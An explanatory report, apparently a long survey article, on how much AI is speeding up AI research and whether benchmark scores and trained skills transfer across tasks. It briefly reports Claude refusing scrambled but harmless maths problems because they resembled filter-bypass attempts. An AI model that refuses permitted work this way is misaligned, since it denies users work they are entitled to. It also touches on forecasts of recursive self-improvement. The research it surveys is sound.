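| Unlimited | 0 | 45 | 45 | 2.2 times |

The general formula is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. With s = 0.55 and k = 12, the project goes about twice as fast. Raising the staff's speedup from 4 to 12 times saves only nine more days, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting. The split between staff time and waiting is invented, so the match with METR's estimate is not evidence that the estimate is right.

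This example is too strict in one way. Researchers with more time could design better experiments and so learn more from each hour of computing. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that allows for this:

R&D speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, making researchers about 3.5 times as fast would double the pace of R&D, and making them 12 times as fast would make R&D 3.9 times as fast. The second result is higher than even the figure of 3 that METR said would not surprise it. Either the formula lets staff effort replace compute too easily, or the employees overestimated how much AI helped them.

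The estimates are quite likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity to be true, Anthropic would have to be just as happy with no AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. A twelvefold gain by the same definition would be a much stronger claim, but staff voting by emoji may have meant something looser, such as how much faster they now finish a piece of code.

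People can also do a task much faster without producing much more of value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason is that AI leads people to do work they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. Kwa gives the example of colleagues who built a web page showing how a project's tasks depended on one another. People can also misjudge how AI affects their speed, as METR's earlier trial with software developers showed.

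Counting code avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa takes that figure and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Using a standard economic formula, he calculates that a researcher would then be √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, this corresponds to an R&D speed-up of about 1.8 times.

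That is close to METR's later judgement of AI's contribution, but it depends on the two exponents and on assuming that a new line of code does as much as an old one. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which is Kwa's rough central estimate from older data, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. A version of his model that includes this correction and also assumes AI helps less with the most important code gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold gain in researcher productivity, which corresponds to an R&D speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5 times. Kwa still thinks code-writing AI alone has probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions or his conclusion.

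### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI can help them build the next version even faster. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and the resulting model makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.2 times as much research, it will take 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months. If both ratios hold, the one after that takes 7.7 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each improvement instead needs 1.8 times as much research as the last, the next takes 14.4 months and the one after that 17.3. AI speeds up research by the same amount in both cases, but progress slows in the second because the research needed grows faster than the speed of research.

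An estimate that AI has made R&D 1.8 times as fast therefore doesn't show whether the loop will sustain itself. Forecasters also need to know how quickly the amount of research required is growing. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would help with that, but Anthropic redacted them. METR said it found no evidence of limits in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it wasn't confident in its final assessment.

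Growing compute could also keep research accelerating without a self-sustaining loop. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies total research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year, even if AI gives researchers no additional help. If compute rose eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, total research effort would rise about fivefold, but AI assistance would account for only a doubling. Progress would rise less than that if improvements became harder to find.

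thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors, less than a year away. METR's main estimate compares only two average rates, one before October 2025 and one after. Those averages can't distinguish a single step up from a pace that keeps rising, and only the second would support such an extrapolation. The signs that some growth rates had recently risen again do favour a rising pace, but METR didn't treat them as settled.

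## How closely scores on different tests move together

Most of the evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. Higher scores on these tasks suggest broader progress only if models that do well on them also tend to do well on other kinds of tasks. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers have applied his approach, factor analysis, to language models. They mostly find strong correlations between tests but disagree about how many separate abilities explain them.

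### How factor analysis works

A researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, like this invented one:

| Model | Algebra | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 80 |

Models with higher algebra scores mostly have higher law and history scores too. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns move together. It is 1 if they rise in exact proportion, 0 if they have no such relationship and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. Three tests give only three pairs to compare, but twelve tests give 66. Factor analysis summarises all those correlations with a few numbers per model. The simplest version uses one number, the general factor:

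z(m, t) = λ_t × g_m + e(m, t)

- z(m, t) is the score of model m on test t, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below the average model.
- g_m is the model's value on the general factor, in the same unit.
- λ_t is the test's loading, which is the correlation between the test and the general factor.
- e(m, t) is everything else, including skill specific to that test and luck.

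If two tests have only the factor in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.63. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (how widely scores spread) that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 49% for the second. If the real correlation is well above 0.63, the tests have something else in common, and the researcher may add a second factor. The ECI also gives each model a single number, but its method assumes one dimension instead of testing for it.

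*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in those scores.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, not how good they are. If every model in the table scored ten points higher on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the pattern of correlations. Under that definition, even a group of weak models could show it. Most people use the term for a level of ability, and a general factor is not evidence that models have reached that level.

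### From one factor to eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 scored on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors together accounted for 82% of the variance. The factors were comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, such as school mathematics and abstract patterns; and language modelling, meaning how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text.

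With so few models, the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced similar groups. The factors were also correlated (comprehension and reasoning at 0.51, for example), so the three-factor solution is compatible with a weaker general factor above them.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another, and counting them all would have been like testing the same person repeatedly, so the main analysis used only 591. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives the average correlation across Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests as 0.73, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the general factor's share of the variance at about 66%. Both figures are higher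 than the equivalent figures for people. Ilić and Gignac also found a smaller factor shared by tests of knowledge and of reading and writing.

Three newer analyses each found one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covered 156 models. Zhu used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of the main tests. Zhu reports that a fourth analysis, by Maimon and colleagues (2026), found eight factors.

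| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | – |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Not given by Zhu |

The studies calculate the shares in slightly different ways, so small differences in the shares mean little. Zhu's 96 rows include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

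Part of the disagreement comes from using different rules to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The researcher repeatedly shuffles each test's scores, which destroys any real relationship between tests, and measures how large a factor appears by chance. A factor in the original data is kept only if it is larger than 95% of those that appear by chance.

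In an example from Krakauer, the two rules give different results on the same data. Among nine models with scores on six tests, the second factor accounted for 1.49 tests' worth of variance. Kaiser's rule would keep it because 1.49 is more than 1, but shuffled data produced a second factor as large as 1.92 often enough that parallel analysis rejected it. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule along with a target for the total variance explained, so a stricter rule might have left them with fewer than eight factors. But parallel analysis can miss real factors in small samples, so failing to find a second factor among 19 models is weak evidence that there isn't one.

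The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. Four of the 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues used were direct or close tests of language modelling, and these four made up the language-modelling factor. A study without such tasks couldn't have found it. With 44 tests, Maimon and colleagues had more chances to include several tests of the same narrow skill.

For the same reason, a factor is general only across the tests in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues gave recent models three tests adapted from psychological tests for people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain a token. The models could see a record of their earlier moves, but several scored near zero on the harder version with pictures. Eleven people with the same kind of record averaged 0.98 out of 1 across all versions. GPT-5's score on one version rose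 from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the picture. It had struggled mainly to use the picture, a weakness that wouldn't show up on text-only benchmarks.

The choice of models can also create a factor. Burnell and colleagues mixed models trained to follow instructions with models trained only to predict text. The instruction-trained models tended to reason better and predict ordinary text worse, which helped to separate reasoning and text prediction into two factors. Much of that difference would disappear in a sample of modern chatbots, since all of them have had instruction training.

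### Whether a benchmark measures what its name claims

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines whether benchmark scores reflect the abilities that researchers want to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A company choosing a model to prepare tax returns cares whether it can do the necessary mathematics, not whether it has seen a benchmark's questions. Kearns cites evidence that changing only the names in arithmetic problems can shift a model's score, which shouldn't happen if the test measures arithmetic alone.

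Correlations are one way to check whether tests measure different abilities. If several mathematics tests correlate more strongly with one another than with law tests, they probably measure something specific to mathematics. If they correlate just as strongly with tests of other subjects, labelling the tests by subject may add little information.

Zhu applied this idea to GDPval and three other "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools. The analysis also included eight benchmarks of academic knowledge, scientific programming and similar skills. After removing the general upward trend over time, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. By the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, they did not.

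Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven predicted 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks. Three factors predicted 81%, removing about a sixth of the remaining error. The improvement was small but hard to explain by chance. This suggests that the three factors hold useful information that a single average leaves out, even though Zhu found no separate economic factor in the first test.

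These results are compatible because the two statistical tests have different requirements. With only 96 rows, a second factor had to account for about 1.57 tests' worth of variance to pass the first, but the observed one accounted for 0.91. The second required only a small, consistent improvement in prediction.

However, the predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability. Using three factors also improved predictions for the other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three could still help predict it. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better, though those methods were less accurate overall. The safest reading is that one number captures most of the differences between these models and misses some smaller ones.

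### Comparing models of similar ability

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker relationships. The study compared published scores for up to twelve models on general benchmarks, such as MMLU and school mathematics, with their scores on agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most correlations were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software.

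Qin and colleagues conclude that agent tasks require distinct skills, such as changing a plan when a step fails. That may be true, but correlations also shrink when a sample contains only models of similar general ability. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball, but it is much less useful for predicting who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

The one-factor equation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.81 on the general factor, which then explains 0.81², or about 66%, of each test's variance. This is realistic, because the general factor explained about 66% of the variance in the study of 591 models. The other 34% of each test's variance is specific to that test. Across all models, the two tests correlate at 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66.

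Now take a group of frontier models with only a tenth of the original variance in the general factor, and suppose the test-specific variance stays the same:

- Variance the tests share: 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066
- Total variance of each test: 0.066 + 0.34 ≈ 0.41
- Correlation: 0.066 / 0.41 ≈ 0.16

The last column of the next table gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one that scores higher on the first test also scores higher on the second. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

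| Variance in the general factor | Correlation between tests | Same model ahead on both |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.66 | 73% |
| A half | 0.49 | 66% |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.16 | 55% |

In the narrowest group, the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other only slightly more than half the time. A buyer choosing between the best current models should therefore test them on the job the buyer needs done.

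The narrow range of scores probably explains much of the result in *APTBench*, since most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and on the school mathematics test. With twelve models, a true correlation of 0.16 would come out negative about three times in ten. Several negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every comparison uses the same few models.

Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which have learned only to predict text, and the agent scores from finished versions of the same models. Any differences in later training would weaken the correlation between the two sets of scores. Zhu compared finished models across a wider range and found that the economic benchmarks, which include agent tasks, correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

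Still, agent tasks may involve some separate skill. Qin and colleagues used records of real agent work to write new questions for base models. Scores on those questions predicted SWE-bench results much better than the general benchmarks did. The set of models was slightly different, so the comparison isn't exact.

A narrower range of ability could also explain the "fall" in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released in the next six months. He attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers tried different designs instead of simply building larger models. But average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, which left less room for models to differ. If the later models were closer in general ability, the share would have fallen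 even without specialisation. Seven models in each group are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Krakauer also saw signs of a second factor that separated difficult mathematics and science from simpler tasks after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Only four models had the necessary scores, too few for parallel analysis, and he treats the finding as unconfirmed.

Scores on different tests can correlate weakly among frontier models even while general progress continues and the general factor still matters. In the worked example, the loadings are 0.81 throughout. A model that is 0.2 standard deviations ahead of another on the general factor has about a 58% chance of scoring higher on any given test. If it is two standard deviations ahead, the chance is about 97%. The general factor can therefore be reliable for comparing a current model with one from several years ago, but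 nearly useless for choosing between two current rivals.

That reliability would weaken if developers trained much harder on some subjects than on others.

### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

In the earlier example of thirty models, algebra and law scores correlated because some models were trained with more computing power and text than others. Model size seems to produce much of the general factor. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a stand-in for size. According to Zhu, when Kearns subtracted the score expected from a model's size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

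Release dates have a similar effect, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that removing the trend over time lowered the general factor's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no change. The two analyses measured the share differently. Removing the trend may also remove real gains in general ability, which may be part of why newer models are better.

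The correlations that remain after these adjustments may not reflect transfer either. Krakauer points out that developers train on much of the same internet text and design their models with known benchmarks in mind. If a company pays mathematicians and lawyers to write training examples, its model may improve at both math and law even if training on one subject doesn't help with the other.

Burnell and colleagues found that two abilities can both improve as models get larger but change in opposite directions when training changes. Larger models were better at both reasoning and language modelling, while models with instruction training tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. The study compared different models and was not an experiment, so other differences between the models could have contributed.

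Krakauer argues that trade-offs of this kind are common beneath the general factor. After he removed the general factor from scores on five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24. But most of this negative correlation comes from the arithmetic of removing the factor. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average mark from that pupil's marks in five subjects, the leftover marks must add up to zero, so a subject above the pupil's average must be offset by others below it. If the leftover marks vary equally in all five subjects, their average correlation must be −0.25. Krakauer's method is slightly different, but all five tests counted almost equally towards his general factor, so the effect is nearly the same. When he removed only the trend over time, all ten correlations stayed positive.

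A general factor can appear even if there is no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores will correlate if the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. For example, if two tests each draw equally on 60 unrelated skills and share 36 of them, their scores will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that models' results on ARC-AGI, often treated as a test of intelligence, don't match their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They recommend measuring how well a model does across many tasks without assuming that one underlying intelligence explains its success. If the models are close in ability, the mismatch is weak support for dropping that assumption, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the mismatch.

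Thomson's example also shows why a correlation can't reveal how much a gain will transfer. Suppose a developer trains a model for the first test:

| Skills that improve equally | Gain on the second test, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| All 60 that the first test uses | 60% |
| Only the 36 that both tests use | 100% |
| Only the 24 that the second test doesn't use | 0% |

The correlation across existing models was 0.6 in every case.

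## Experiments on whether an ability carries over to a related task

Researchers can't tell from correlations how far a gain in one ability carries over to another, so they have to run experiments. Some alter a familiar task so that it still needs the same skill, then measure how far a model's score falls. Others train a model on one subject and test it on other subjects before and after that training.

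### Altering a familiar task

Addition in base 9 works the same way as in ordinary base 10, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 = 100. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, when asked to work step by step, added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% of the time in base 9. It had mostly interpreted the instruction correctly, since it could name the next number after a given one in base 9 about 90% of the time. It did better in base 16 (74.0%), which is further from base 10 but common in computing, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10.

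GPT-4 had the same trouble with code. It correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 73.5% of the time under the normal rules and 24.8% of the time when lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0.

Wu and colleagues didn't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting. Most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, and models that did well on the standard versions tended to do well on the altered ones too. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. Some of the altered tasks may also be inherently harder. For example, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

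*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that know a fact in one direction can also give it in reverse. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities. Given those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

Outsiders don't know which facts GPT-4 saw in which order, so the researchers also trained GPT-3 on facts they had invented, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training facts put the description first, as in this example, GPT-3 gave the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. The second test was harsh because the description had to match word for word, but GPT-3 also failed when the training facts put the name first. Given the description,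 it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they learn facts during training. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it doesn't necessarily make A more probable after B.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned each problem into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. For another test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

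| Alteration | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in base 9 | GPT-4 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Numbering lists from 1 | GPT-4 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Reversing an invented fact | GPT-3 | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| New names and numbers | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| New names and numbers | o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Irrelevant clause | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 63.1% |
| Irrelevant clause | o1-preview | 96.0% | 77.4% |

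The weakest claim in *GSM-Symbolic* is that new names and numbers hurt performance. GPT-4o's score barely fell, and o1-preview's drop amounts to about three questions in a hundred. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions of the questions also contained larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder and explains some of the remaining drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their own results would not be significant under a different standard test. These criticisms do not apply to the finding that adding an irrelevant clause hurts performance, which Długosz and colleagues did not retest. GPT-4o's score fell 32 points when the clause was added.

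### Which gaps have closed

Strong models can now handle most changes to the wording of a school problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Changes in format and phrasing had little effect on the stronger models, and only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems included distracting context.

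In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, in much stranger ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the letters of each word or interleaved two problems word by word. They used the prompt to explain nearly every alteration.

| Model | Average drop over 13 alterations |
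|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score fell mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it looked like an attempt to bypass them. Answers that exceeded a length limit also counted as wrong, so the two open models may have failed some problems they could have solved with a higher limit. Even strong models had unexpected weaknesses. Gemini scored 99% on one set of problems when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

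Simple typing errors can lower a model's accuracy more than an elaborate code does. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips cut GPT-5.4's average accuracy by about 15 percentage points even with its reasoning mode on, the largest drop among the frontier systems tested. Typing errors can destroy information, though, whereas a reader can undo all of Golikov's alterations.

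Irrelevant details still mislead smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added such details to word problems in Bengali. Reasoning models held up better than others, but their scores still fell by 14 to 20 points, and they wrote about five times as much text. Scores for models without reasoning training fell by up to 41 points.

The reversal gap has narrowed mainly where researchers trained models specifically to close it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and results on reversed facts improved greatly. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

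Reasoning helps less. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that learned to propose possible answers and check each one against what it remembered. It did better on the dataset from *The Reversal Curse*, but still worse than a model with the fact in its prompt. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that reasoning can rearrange facts already in a model's context, but doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve them from memory. The gap matters less in practice if the model can look up the fact.

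Progress is less certain on tasks whose rules contradict what models have learned. When *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, even the larger models tended to revert to the ordinary rules. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made small changes to well-known logic puzzles and found that eleven leading models often gave the original puzzle's solution.

Reasoning training seems to help with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the pieces on a chessboard in its starting position with one piece missing or swapped. All three reasoning models scored above 26%, compared with below 10% for the two others, but they were still usually wrong. The newest frontier models may have improved a great deal in the year since.

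### Training on one subject and testing on others

A model that solves an altered problem may have a general skill, or its developer may have trained it on similar alterations. Training experiments can distinguish between these explanations because the researchers know what they added to the training. Minerva's mathematical training, described earlier, helped more on some tests than on others, even within mathematics.

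Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. All of them did well on mathematics. The researchers also tested them on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, coding and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. They summarised the results in a transferability index:

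transferability index = relative gain on other tasks / relative gain in mathematics × 100%

If a model's mathematics scores rose by 40% and its coding scores by 10%, its index for coding would be 25%. A negative index means the model got worse at the other task. Gains carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others.

Those models differed in size, data and training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other domains, but training the model to imitate written solutions often damaged its general abilities. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model already produces, while imitation teaches it someone else's way of writing and changes more of what it had learned.

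Gains from imitation can be narrow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 word problems that each had one extra clause affecting the answer. The model got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken a related skill. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) used it to teach a coding model to write programs in less common languages such as Lisp. With one worked example in the prompt, the model's accuracy on word problems with two extra clauses fell from 58.8% to 20.1%. A reward that accounted for answer length prevented much of the loss. With this change, accuracy without a worked example rose from 29.8% to 67.3%. Whether a skill carried over therefore depended on details of the reward as well as on the subject.

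*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares reinforcement learning across six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. The researchers built a dataset of 92,000 examples called Guru, used it to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 17 tasks.

| Domain | Did training on other domains help? |
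|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science | Yes, readily |
| Logic, simulation, tables | Little; these needed their own training examples |

The text that models first learn from contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, but much less of the other three. Reinforcement learning on code may therefore improve mathematics by helping a model use knowledge it already has, for instance by working more carefully. It would then help less in areas where the model lacks that knowledge. Such transfer is limited but could still be valuable, since a frontier model has read something about most subjects.

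Transfer looks strongest in the subjects that most benchmarks cover, so a researcher who tested only mathematics, code and science would overestimate it. The final Guru models set records among open models trained on open data, but they had been trained on all six domains, so their broad improvement may not have come from transfer.

Some training carries over to altered tasks. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that models trained on problems full of irrelevant details also ignored such details better in unfamiliar kinds of problems. Training on standard problems alone carries over less well. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models after reinforcement learning. When problems introduced rules contrary to fact, one model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the other's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

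All these training experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones. A larger model trained on many subjects may transfer more of what it learns to related tasks, but AI companies rarely publish experiments that would test this.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't practised. In the first version, from 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. The second version keeps the format but requires the solver to combine several rules. By February 2026, the best score on it was 84.6%.

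The third version replaced the grid puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games in which players get no instructions and have to discover the goal, how the game works and what to do. An early preview had six games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each had eight to ten levels and that every new level introduced new mechanics. People can solve all the games in the full test, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026.

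| | ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Complete from the start | Found by acting |
| Goal | Produce the right grid | Unstated |
| Examples | A few solved pairs | None |
| Memory | Little needed | Needed across many turns |
| Score | Share of correct grids | Depends on efficiency compared with people |

The gap between 84.6% and 0.5% is strong evidence that skill at static puzzles didn't carry over to unfamiliar games. It doesn't show which ability was missing, because the games added several requirements at once. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning, memory and working out goals among them. The scoring also makes the gap look larger, since a model loses credit if it takes far more moves than a person to finish a level. Both figures are records, so they may come from different models.

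Most of the gap closed within six months. On the full test, the ARC Prize Foundation scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September. On the same day as the September result, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that passes information between a model and a game).

The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what a model keeps from earlier turns. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change to the description or pictures that an agent receives as a change to the test, and keeps both fixed when comparing agents. By that rule, only the 62.7% is comparable with earlier scores. The 37-point difference still suggests that many of Astra's failures on the standard harness came from losing track of what had happened, and fewer from being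 unable to work out the games.

Suppose two companies each reach 60% on a test like this. One trained its model on programming and office work, and the model learned to explore and remember well enough to handle games it had never practised. The other hired people to build thousands of small games that come without instructions, then trained its model on them with reinforcement learning. Both scores are genuine, because neither model had seen the test's hidden games and so neither could have memorised the answers. But only the first score is evidence that ability spreads from ordinary work to unfamiliar problems. The second shows transfer from practice games to similar games, which is useful but much narrower.

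Outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to what happened with ARC-AGI-3 because they don't know what the companies trained on. The test had been public in some form since its July 2025 preview, so developers had plenty of time to prepare. A model's first score on a kind of test that nobody has seen is better evidence of transfer than a later model's score on the same test. To find out how far Astra's ability spreads, researchers would need to give the unchanged model a new test that differs from ARC-AGI-3 as much as ARC-AGI-3 did from the grid puzzles.

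### Memorisation, wording, missing skills and targeted training

Test questions often end up in training data (contamination). Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is one reason 21 of their 25 models did better on the original problems than on most of the new versions. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from word problems, and GPT-4o still gave the expected answer 36.6% of the time. That looks like memorisation, although a reader can often guess the missing question. For example, after a story about kiwis picked on three days, the obvious question is how many kiwis there are. The researchers also found that models repeated the steps they used for the full problem, which either memorisation or guessing the question could explain.

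Memorised questions can explain only part of the evidence. Changing the numbers in GSM8K questions didn't hurt GPT-4o's performance, as it should have if the model had memorised them. Memorised methods are a more plausible problem, because a model could learn the usual steps for a type of question and use them whenever it sees a similar one. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), models did worse on some heavily altered problems with three steps than on original ones with seven, so length doesn't explain why the altered problems were hard.

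A cleverly matched experiment separates sensitivity to wording from a failure to understand. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared three kinds of unnecessary clause:

| Added clause | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| No numbers | None detected |
| Numbers in a plain description | 5 to 7 points |
| The same numbers in a clause that seems to call for a calculation | 10 points |

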